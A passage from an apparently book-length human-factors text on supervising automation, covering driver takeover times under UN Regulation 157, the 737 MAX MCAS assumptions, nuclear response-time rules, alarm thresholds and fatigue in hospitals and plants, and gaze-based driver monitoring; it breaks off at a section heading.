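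None of the 48 drivers hit the obstacle, whereas more than a quarter did in the earlier Volvo experiments, which gave no warning. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the request, which made clear that the driver was now responsible. The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The drivers were Volvo employees who had just practised the handover several times, knew that a request could come at any moment, and drove at no more than 70 kilometres an hour. In a simulator experiment that Pipkorn and colleagues describe, the request came only 5 or 7 seconds before a crash, and accelerations were two to three times as high as in manual driving.

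An earlier request gives the person more time to take over but, like the early collision warnings mentioned before, is more often needless. Suppose the automation can detect a certain kind of hazard 20 seconds ahead, such as a van stopped partly in the lane, and half of the remaining hazards clear every 10 seconds. Of 100 such hazards, 25 will still be there when the car arrives. With a time budget of 20 seconds, the car makes 100 requests, 75 of them needless. With 10 seconds, it makes 50, of which 25 are needless. With 5 seconds, it makes about 35, of which about 10 are needless, roughly a seventh as many as with 20 seconds.

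A needless handover annoys the driver and puts someone who has just been reading in charge of a car that could have kept driving itself. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them. They propose that the overall effect follows a curve that rises steeply as the time budget grows, peaks somewhat beyond the takeover time, and then declines slowly, but nobody has measured this curve yet. It probably applies much less to events that can't clear by themselves. For example, a motorway exit will still be there in a minute, so a car following a planned route can announce it early with little downside.

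Liang and colleagues suggest adapting the time budget to the driver, using a camera and other sensors to predict how long that driver will need on each occasion. A car could then give a driver with a phone in hand more notice than one who is looking at the road. This works only if the car detects the problem early enough to vary the notice. When an obstacle appears at the edge of the sensors' range, distance and speed determine the time budget, and the car can lengthen it only by slowing down.

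### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The best-known legal requirement is in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and at first limited these cars to 60 kilometres an hour, in effect to traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 in January 2023, but a car approved for more than 60 must also be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop.

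Under the regulation, the car must keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and within four seconds it must make the warning more insistent and add a vibration or something similar. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, a controlled stop with the hazard lights on, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The driver can still take over while the car is stopping, and so has longer than the ten seconds people often cite, as the Department for Transport's report does.

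The car should brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the stop. At that rate, a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. Including the first ten seconds, the total is 19 seconds and 524 metres. The London phone player who takes 16 seconds would take over while the car was still moving at about 40 kilometres an hour.

If a driver takes longer than ten seconds to take over, the car therefore stops instead of crashing, so it matters less that 6 percent of people playing on a phone might miss the deadline. But a car stopped on a motorway is still a hazard to everyone behind it. The regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

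For an expected event, such as the exit it has to take, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, such as heavy rain or missing lane markings, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop at once, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements.

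When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver. It defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent. The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it is allowed to operate.

The rules for switching the system off distinguish between holding the wheel and being in control. If a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request to take over, the car may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors. The car must switch off any film on its own screens when it makes the request, but it can't do the same to a phone. If it detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it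 may weaken or suppress that input, which gives some protection against a driver who wrenches the wheel when taking over.

Ten seconds looks like a reasonable compromise between giving slow drivers enough time and avoiding long delays, but the regulation doesn't explain how its drafters chose the number. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation. In 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a further supplement to a vote scheduled for June. The UN had also scheduled a vote that month on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would require manufacturers to document a case that the whole system is safe. To make that case, a manufacturer would need evidence about its own handovers, including the slow ones, and could not just cite a number of seconds.

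Cars that the driver must supervise throughout come under a separate United Nations rule, Regulation 171, in force since September 2024.

### Four seconds in a cockpit

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of assuming a short response time and making no provision for a longer one. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on their control columns, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

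Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

The difference between four seconds and ten was large because MCAS kept moving the stabiliser, at 0.27 degrees per second and by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. A pilot who responded after four seconds would have had about 1.1 degrees to undo. After ten seconds, MCAS would have completed the full 2.5 degrees, and the pilot would have been pulling against a much heavier control column.

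Boeing had tested the four-second assumption, but with an easier problem than the crews later faced. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor fault that would cause this movement. On the accident flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had to work out which warnings to believe. The test pilots had to notice only one symptom and apply a known remedy, so the tests covered the noticing and acting steps of a takeover but left out most of the understanding step.

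The board recommended that manufacturers take account of all the alerts a failure might produce when they estimate how pilots will respond. Boeing also changed MCAS. Since the aircraft returned to service in late 2020, the system has compared two sensors, acted only once per event, and never pushed the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. These changes make a slow response much less likely to be fatal. Pilot training changed as well.

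### Thirty minutes in a control room

Nuclear engineers assume the opposite. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), expects automatic systems to handle, without human help, any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. German practice has a similar 30-minute rule. The safety analysis must show that the plant stays safe during that time even if nobody in the control room does anything.

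Half an hour is far longer than an operator needs to press a button, but it allows for hundreds of simultaneous alarms and gives a colleague time to notice if the first diagnosis is wrong. The period has to cover the slowest plausible crew in the worst conditions, since a reactor accident is too serious for a designer to accept that 6 percent of crews will be late. It also gives operators a reason not to rush, which matters because over-reactions often start with rushing.

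American practice has allowed shorter times for some actions if the plant's owner can show that operators will complete them in time. In 1997 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reminded plant owners that replacing an automatic action with a manual one changes what they ask of people.

Operators may act during the half hour in which a modern safety analysis assumes they do nothing. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and began to replace the cooling water escaping through a stuck valve. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut one pump down and throttled the other because a misleading gauge made the system seem too full. The reactor core later partly melted. If the operators had done nothing for half an hour, the pumps would probably have kept the core covered. A designer who gives people time to think may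 therefore also have to make the protection harder to switch off during that time.

The 30-minute allowance for reactors wouldn't work for cars, because a reactor can shut itself down and be cooled where it stands, while a car at speed has to keep steering until it stops. The reasoning behind it can still be applied to cars, and Regulation 157 partly does this by requiring the car to stay safe for as long as the person might take to respond. Boeing's assessment instead required the pilots to respond quickly enough to keep the aircraft safe.

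### At 130 kilometres an hour

A car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver takes ten seconds to take over and then brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs another 130 metres to stop. If the driver were the only protection against a stationary obstacle, the car would have to detect the obstacle from almost half a kilometre away.

| Speed (km/h) | Distance in 10 seconds (m) | Distance to stop (m) | Detection distance needed (m) |
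|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 167 | 28 | 195 |
| 100 | 278 | 77 | 355 |
| 130 | 361 | 130 | 491 |

Manufacturers typically rate long-range automotive radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) at 200 to 300 metres. Rain, a bend or a lorry in front can shorten that range considerably, and a car may need to get closer before its sensors can distinguish a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a sign. A good sensor could still give a driver ten seconds' warning at 60 kilometres an hour, the original limit in Regulation 157, but not at 130, when the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

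Suppose the sensors recognise the obstacle at 250 metres. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car will reach it in 6.9 seconds. To stop in time, braking has to start within 3.3 seconds at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, or within 4.7 seconds with emergency braking at 8. The Swedish drivers took 4.4 to 5 seconds on average just to switch the automation off. By the lognormal estimate, more than half of the London phone players would not have taken over within 3.3 seconds, and more than a third would not have done so within 4.7. Some would hurry more once they looked up and saw a stopped lorry ahead.

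The car itself has plenty of time. If it starts braking as soon as it recognises the obstacle, it can stop within the 250 metres at 2.6 metres per second squared, which is gentler than the controlled stop in Regulation 157. That takes about 14 seconds. A driver who wants to steer round the obstacle can take over during them, and if the driver does nothing the car stops anyway. (How machines should act when nobody responds, and what can go wrong when they do, comes up later.)

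The same calculation works for other speeds and sensors. If the sensors see R metres, the person needs T seconds and the car brakes at b, the highest speed v at which the person can be the fallback satisfies

vT + v²/2b = R

With a range R of 250 metres, a takeover time T of 10 seconds and a braking rate b of 5 metres per second squared, the maximum speed v is 20.7 metres per second, or about 75 kilometres an hour. If fog or a bend cuts the range to 150 metres, the maximum speed falls to about 48 kilometres an hour. The designer should take T from the slow end of the distribution and R from poor conditions, because a slow driver and a wet road can easily coincide.

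At motorway speed, the car has to deal alone with any obstacle it detects with its own sensors, because a person who has been allowed to look away can't take over in time. The same person can reasonably be the first choice for handling events of which the car has a minute's warning, such as exits, the end of a mapped road or roadworks reported by other vehicles, as long as the car will stop safely if nobody responds. A sudden sensor failure is the hardest case, because the car can't keep driving safely while it waits for the driver. A designer who wants to give the driver ten seconds to take over therefore has to fit a second set of sensors and brakes that can keep the car driving safely for that time and then stop it if the driver hasn't responded.

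A driver who is watching the road, as Level 2 requires, may have more time than the sensors would allow. Such a driver doesn't have to put anything down before braking, and on a straight road in clear weather can see stopped traffic from much further away than 250 metres. But that advantage disappears when a vehicle ahead blocks the view.

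## Deciding when an alarm should sound

Most supervisors can't watch everything they are responsible for, so designers give them alarms. A takeover request is one kind of alarm, and most experiments on takeover time used justified requests. In practice, alarms are often wrong, and people who work with them soon change how they respond.

### A second detector

An alarm has a sensitivity and a threshold, just as a supervisor does. When it sounds, the supervisor looks at the situation and applies their own threshold. If the supervisor looks only when the alarm sounds, the two detectors work in series, and the supervisor acts only if the evidence passes both thresholds. This filters out many false alarms, but the supervisor can't catch a danger the alarm misses.

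In the earlier example, a supervisor with a sensitivity of 3 faced 10,000 situations, 10 of them dangerous, and a miss was 100 times as bad as a needless intervention. Suppose the supervisor now gets an equally sensitive alarm with a threshold of 2. It sounds in about 8 of the dangerous situations and 227 of the harmless ones. When it sounds, the chance of danger rises from one in 1,000 to one in 28, and when it stays silent, the chance falls to about one in 6,000. The supervisor's best threshold therefore changes from 2.27 without the alarm to 1.06 when it sounds and 2.87 when it is silent.

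| Arrangement | Situations to examine | Dangers caught, of 10 | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor without an alarm | 10,000 | 7.7 | 117 |
| Supervisor acts on every alarm without looking | 0 | 8.4 | 227 |
| Supervisor examines only the alarms | 236 | 8.2 | 33 |
| Supervisor examines everything and adjusts the threshold | 10,000 | 9.1 | 53 |

An alarm that is wrong 27 times out of 28 can therefore still be very useful. It spares the supervisor nearly all the watching, and a supervisor who examines only the alarms makes fewer errors of both kinds than one without an alarm. But the calculation assumes that the alarm and the supervisor use independent evidence. If both depend on the same camera, fog on the lens will cause errors in both.

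It also assumes that people adjust their thresholds by the right amount, which they generally don't. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people shift their threshold in the direction the aid indicates, but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a sensitivity of 3 gave people its verdicts and an estimate of how certain each one was. People combined this advice with their own judgement poorly, and their performance came close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers considered. Pairs of people working together did considerably better.

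### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking or acting when it is silent. A nurse complies by running to the bed at every alarm, and relies on the alarm by doing paperwork while it is silent.

In principle, compliance, meaning a supervisor's readiness to act when an alarm sounds, should depend on the share of alarms that are true, so false alarms should reduce it. Reliance, meaning readiness to assume all is well when the alarm is silent, should depend on the share of silences that are safe, so missed dangers should reduce it. When danger is rare, even a mediocre alarm is nearly always right when it is silent, while most of its alarms are false. A supervisor may then be right to trust its silence much more than its alarms.

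Compliance and reliance can each lead to both needless interventions and missed dangers. A supervisor who complies with a false alarm intervenes needlessly, and one who has stopped complying misses the real danger. Relying too much on the alarm means missing any danger it fails to detect. Relying on it too little distracts the supervisor from other work and brings back the needless interventions that the alarm was supposed to prevent.

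In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that both kinds of dependence rise with the accuracy they should be based on. When people could check the aid's advice, they did so more often as the advice got worse. Missed dangers seemed to prompt more checking than false alarms did, although the difference could have been due to chance.

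### Crying wolf

People who hear many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, while the rest answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

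Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels like a fair compromise. If 75 percent of alarms are true, answering all of them is the right response 75 percent of the time. Answering a random 75 percent of them gives the right response only 62.5 percent of the time, because the person ignores some true alarms and still answers some false ones.

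*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The 56 participants ordered supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product, and they could not verify its results. When 10 percent of the alarms were true, participants came to respond to only about 16 percent of them, but they responded to nearly all when 70 or 90 percent were true.

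Participants behaved very differently from one another, although on average they seemed to answer alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all of them. Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in the experiment, where participants lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm, but it would be much less reasonable where a miss could kill someone.

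The researchers then let 80 new participants check each container before deciding. Each check took about eight seconds and stopped them from doing their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98 percent of the time. They did worse, at 82 percent, when 70 percent of the alarms were true, because they often acted without checking.

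Checking took time, and the groups with mostly false or evenly mixed alarms completed about 19 percent fewer supply orders than similar groups had in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. In a further experiment, though, people with more work to do began to ignore alarms again. A supervisor may therefore tolerate many false alarms when there is time to check them but ignore alarms on a busy shift.

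### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and missed alarms. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 trials there was a failure, meaning that the gauge went out of range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for every failure but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were therefore right in 60 percent of trials.

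| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Sensitivity to failures (d') |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms, no misses | 1.91 | 2.04 |
| Many misses, no false alarms | 0.88 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm gave false alarms took more than twice as long to report a failure as students with no alarm, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. Their alarm had signalled every failure, but they had learned to check before responding, and they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Students whose alarm missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds on average when it did sound. They had almost stopped relying on its silence, accepting it in only 5 percent of the cases where the alarm had missed a failure.

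False alarms also reduced reliance. This group's alarm never missed a failure, so participants had no reason to look at the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their steering suffered even then, which suggests that they kept looking. Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations, including that a false alarm is much easier to notice than a missed failure and may lower trust in the whole system.

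These results suggest setting the alarm's threshold high, but other experiments suggest setting it low. Schuler describes a 2007 study by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots steered while an aid warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. The pilots did better on both the warnings and the steering when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

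In a driving simulator, misses harmed drivers' response times and trust more than false alarms did. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, had 60 young drivers complete 18-minute drives in a car that was supposed to request a takeover when an obstacle appeared. The car made one, three or six errors in the 15 events of each drive (93, 80 or 60 percent reliability). Half of the drivers also searched for a letter on a tablet. After the car missed an obstacle, drivers took 0.41 seconds longer to respond to the next takeover situation. After a false request, they responded 0.14 seconds faster, a difference small enough to be chance. They also trusted the car less when its errors were misses than when they were false requests.

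Misses seem to have been most disruptive when they were rarest. When the car made only one error per drive, drivers busy with the tablet took 6.1 seconds to take over if the car failed to warn them and 4.5 seconds if it warned them correctly. This resembles the first-failure effect, although drivers who get no warning will tend to respond later anyway.

The experiments' results differ partly because the alarms' errors had different consequences. In Dixon's task, a miss and a false alarm each spoiled one trial. In the car, a miss left the driver facing an unexpected obstacle, while a false request led at worst to an unnecessary lane change on a clear road. Dixon's students also heard more false alarms, 32 in 40 minutes compared with at most six in a drive for Chen and Liu's drivers. One false alarm may do almost no harm, even if dozens lead people to check before acting. A designer therefore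 can't assume that either error is always worse, and should test the alarm at the error rates and stakes its users will face.

### The 70 percent rule

Researchers often cite a minimum reliability of about 70 percent, below which an aid is supposedly worse than none. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They scored 35 comparisons of people with and without an imperfect aid and fitted a line to the results. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 percent, plus or minus 7 percentage points.

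Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*, using stricter criteria and measuring the size of each effect. Their line crossed at 65 percent, but with an uncertainty range of 39 to 72 percent. Only two of the 12 studies they included showed any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using very similar tasks. Without those two, they could not have calculated a crossing point.

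Another experiment suggests that an aid near the limit may still improve detection, but without saving the operator any attention. In *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey had 65 engineering students fly a simulator and watch four engine gauges, with alarms that signalled between 69 and 94 percent of malfunctions. All the groups with alarms detected more malfunctions, including those the alarm signalled, than a group without one. But students with the least reliable alarm ended up looking at the gauges about as much as those who had none. They caught about 75 percent of the malfunctions their alarm missed, compared with 51 percent for students with the most reliable alarm, although this difference was not statistically significant.

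The rule's bigger weakness is that reliability is a single accuracy score, which counts every silence in a safe situation as correct. The alarm in the worked example scores 97.7 percent, although only one in 28 of its alarms is true. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with Conflict Probe, a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability exceeded the 65 percent limit when they counted all the pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and fell below it when they counted none. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. An evaluator should therefore ask for both the share of alarms that are true and the share of dangers that trigger an alarm, instead of a single reliability figure.

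### Alarms at the bedside

Hospital monitors produce alarms at rates that few laboratory experiments approach. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of intensive care research, reports that the share of alarms needing no action is up to 94 percent in recent syntheses and 72 to 99 percent in older studies. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites an average of about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every 53 seconds.

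In most of these alarms, the monitor has measured correctly. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which about 71 percent of alarms were valid and 15 percent false. For example, a patient's oxygen level may dip below the limit and recover within seconds, so the alarm is accurate but the nurse has nothing to do. Changing the limits or adding a short delay might prevent such alarms, but better sensors would not.

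Doctors and nurses call the result alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes the international standard for medical alarms, which associates alarm fatigue with a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response. Much of it may be the cry-wolf effect rather than tiredness, and rest would not cure that part.

In a 2017 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital to measure how quickly they responded to alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred needed action, and the median response took about ten minutes. Responses slowed over a shift, from about 6 minutes in the second hour to 14 in the eighth. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in about 4 minutes, half the time their more experienced colleagues took. This is some of the clearest evidence that newcomers answer alarms more readily than veterans. It doesn't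 show that the veterans were worse nurses, because nearly all the alarms they were slow to answer were harmless. The median response to alarms for a possibly lethal heart rhythm was just over a minute, so nurses were not treating all alarms alike.

Hospitals can remove many alarms without new technology. In 2014 Whalen and colleagues reported that a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center had cut audible alarms by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to 10,000. The ward silenced low-level warnings, raised some serious ones to the highest priority and let nurses adjust limits to the patient. The study compared one ward before and after the change, and was too small to show whether the change caused rare missed emergencies. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study by Bi and others in which training in alarm management, including individual settings, reduced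 both alarm fatigue and false alarms. The paper also cites a finding that nurses often keep the default settings, so permission to change them may not be enough.

### Alarm limits in control rooms

Process plants have had explicit limits on alarm rates since the late 1990s. In July 1994 an explosion and fire struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms. They came at a rate of one every 2.4 seconds, far too fast for anyone to read them and work out what was wrong.

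The best-known guidance on alarm rates is Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body. It says that in normal operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes. The American standard ISA-18.2 uses similar figures.

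These limits come mainly from surveys of operators and plants and from industry experience, and no experiment established that performance collapses just beyond them. But the basic reasoning is sound. If an operator needs three minutes to read an alarm, find the cause, correct it and confirm that the correction worked, one alarm every ten minutes takes up 30 percent of the operator's time. One alarm a minute creates three times as much work as the operator can do, so the operator has to guess which alarms to skip.

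Control-room practice also defines alarms more strictly. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals a condition that requires a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the message belongs in a log or on a display. Most intensive care alarms wouldn't meet that definition. The nurse with two patients gets an alarm every 53 seconds, a rate that the British guidance would consider very likely unacceptable.

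A plant can meet an alarm rate limit and still have a poor alarm system, because it can switch off alarms that operators need, and because a monthly average can hide an hour like the one at Milford Haven. An evaluator should check the worst ten minutes as well as the average, and which alarms the plant removed.

### Setting the alarm's threshold

Engineers usually set alarm thresholds low because missing a danger seems worse than raising a false alarm. This makes sense if we consider only the alarm, but the supervisor's response can reverse the benefit. Suppose that supervisors in the worked example can't check whether an alarm is true, and that they respond to alarms at random, at a rate equal to the share of alarms that are true.

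| Alarm threshold | Alarms in 10,000 situations | Share true | Dangers signalled, of 10 | Dangers answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,595 | 0.6% | 9.8 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 2 | 236 | 3.6% | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 27% | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 5 | 57% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 83% | 1.6 | 1.3 |

People respond to the fewest dangers when they have the alarm that signals the most. Real supervisors would do better, because they usually have some evidence of their own and tend to answer more alarms than strict matching implies. Still, no threshold in the table gives a good result. If danger is this rare and people can't check the alarms, the designer needs a more sensitive alarm or a machine that acts without waiting for people.

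A low threshold is much safer if people can check alarms quickly, because they can discard the false ones and lose mainly time. The designer should therefore decide how people will check an alarm before deciding when it should sound.

### Graded alarms and escalation

A designer can use several thresholds instead of one. Suppose the alarm in the example shows an amber light at 2 and sounds a red alarm at 3. About one red alarm in four is then true, compared with one amber light in 64. A supervisor can respond to red at once and look at amber when time allows. In theory, this reduces misses because people have more reason to trust red, and it reduces needless interventions because supervisors only have to look when the light is amber.

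The evidence for such likelihood alarms is weaker than the argument for them. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, people performed about equally well whether an aid gave a plain yes or no or a graded judgement. Showing the aid's confidence as numbers, words or positions on a scale did not make them use the aid efficiently. Schuler told people how often an aid's alarms and silences were right, and they adapted only slightly faster than people who had to find out for themselves. A graded alarm probably helps most when each grade calls for a different action, because the supervisor then doesn't have to work out a response from the probabilities.

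Designers can also use a different sense for each grade of alarm. A light is easy to overlook but does little harm when it is false. A sound reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, and a vibrating seat or wristband alerts one person without disturbing the room. In the takeover experiments, people responded over a second faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. But a signal that is hard to ignore also interrupts people when it is false, and a sudden loud one may startle a supervisor into overreacting.

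Escalation reduces both problems by starting with the mildest signal and adding sound or touch only if the danger grows or the person doesn't respond. Each step uses up part of the time budget. With 30 minutes in hand, a control room can afford to start with a light, but a car three seconds from a collision can't. (Alerts to drivers who have stopped watching the road come up in the next section.)

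### Repeated alarms and the meaning of silence

A measurement that hovers around a limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times. Engineers can require the reading to stay over the limit for several seconds before the alarm sounds, or to fall well below it before the alarm can sound again. They can also combine alarms with a common cause into one. In a 2009 study of intensive care, Görges and colleagues calculated that a 19-second delay would have removed about two-thirds of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to nothing useful.

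Removing these alarms should make people more likely to respond to the rest, but it can also cause them to miss real problems. A nineteen-second delay may be harmless for a patient whose oxygen level dips briefly, but it uses up time needed to treat a patient whose heart has stopped. Urgent alarms therefore need shorter delays or none. An alarm that someone has silenced should also sound again if the condition gets worse, because the second signal carries new information.

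Silence can also mean that the alarm has stopped working. On Air France 447, the computers treated the readings behind the stall warning as invalid when the measured airspeed was very low. According to the BEA, the warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. A crew who relied on the silence would have been wrong about both the stall and the remedy. A system should give a separate signal when its alarm can no longer measure the danger.

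### Giving a reason with the alarm

An alarm message that includes a reason, such as "pressure high in tank 4", can help the supervisor find the right display, which saves time when the alarm is true. It is less useful for recognizing a false alarm, because the message usually repeats the conclusion that triggered the alarm. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, for example, had a specific but incorrect reason for firing, that an anti-radiation missile was approaching.

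Manzey's experiments suggest that supervisors benefit more from evidence they can judge for themselves. The participants who stopped ignoring alarms had access to an image of the container that always showed its true condition. A car could show the camera picture with the suspected obstacle marked, and a monitor could show the last 30 seconds of the heart trace beside the alarm. This should reduce needless interventions, because the supervisor can see when nothing is wrong. It should also reduce misses, because a person who can check an alarm has less reason to ignore it.

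The image in the experiment was perfect and took eight seconds to check. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and eight seconds is longer than many drivers would have. When there isn't time to check, the supervisor can only comply with the alarm or not. A reason displayed beside the alarm may then matter more afterwards, when the supervisor wants to know whether the alarm was right.

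## Keeping the supervisor attentive

Unlike the alarms described so far, which warn a supervisor about the machine or its surroundings, a driver monitoring system warns about the supervisor's own inattention. It uses sensors, usually including a camera, to estimate whether the driver is attending to the road, and issues an alert if the driver seems not to be. Like any alarm, it can miss an inattentive driver or needlessly alert an attentive one. A further difficulty is that no sensor in a car measures attention, so carmakers have to infer it from what the driver's hands and eyes are doing.

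### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

The older method measures torque, the small twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. In one Ford system, the first prompt comes after 15 seconds, and a car at 75 miles an hour covers half a kilometre in that time.

A steering-wheel torque sensor may not register a light, steady grip, and a weight fixed to the wheel can produce the same reading as a driver's hands. Torque is also a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. In 2018 a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone when the car he was supposed to be supervising hit a highway barrier, killing him. In the Volvo test-track experiments described earlier, drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle about as often as those who didn't.

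Newer cars point a camera at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for European buyers, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that follows only the head will miss a driver who glances down at a phone without moving their head. Following the eyes is harder because objects can block the camera's view. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) expects systems to work when the driver wears a face mask or clear glasses. Systems may stop working if the driver wears very dark sunglasses or a cap, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds.

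Even a perfect eye-tracking camera would measure only where drivers look, and nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the road.

### One second in five

Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how much a gaze camera can miss. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways if they keep watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

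A camera on the Ford's steering column sorted the driver's gaze into zones, and only looking at the windscreen counted as watching the road. If the driver looked elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car gave an alert. If the driver still didn't look up, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 miles an hour or stopped. But looking at the windscreen for 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer.

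On the evening of 24 February 2024, one of these cars was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and make the car brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. The automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not detect the Honda as a hazard.

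The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen, in looks of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the alert timer, so the car gave no warning and the system recorded him as attentive.

Glances this short are poor protection against rare hazards. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people saw brief clips of road scenes. When only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, they missed 57 percent of the hazards, although these were sudden and obvious.

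He had also received two alerts for longer looks away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The later one came in time to be useful, when the Honda was about 267 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. At 74.7 miles an hour, a driver who takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 178 metres to stop. If he had looked up at the alert and kept looking, he would have had two to three seconds to work out that the Honda wasn't moving.

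### A phone at the top of the wheel

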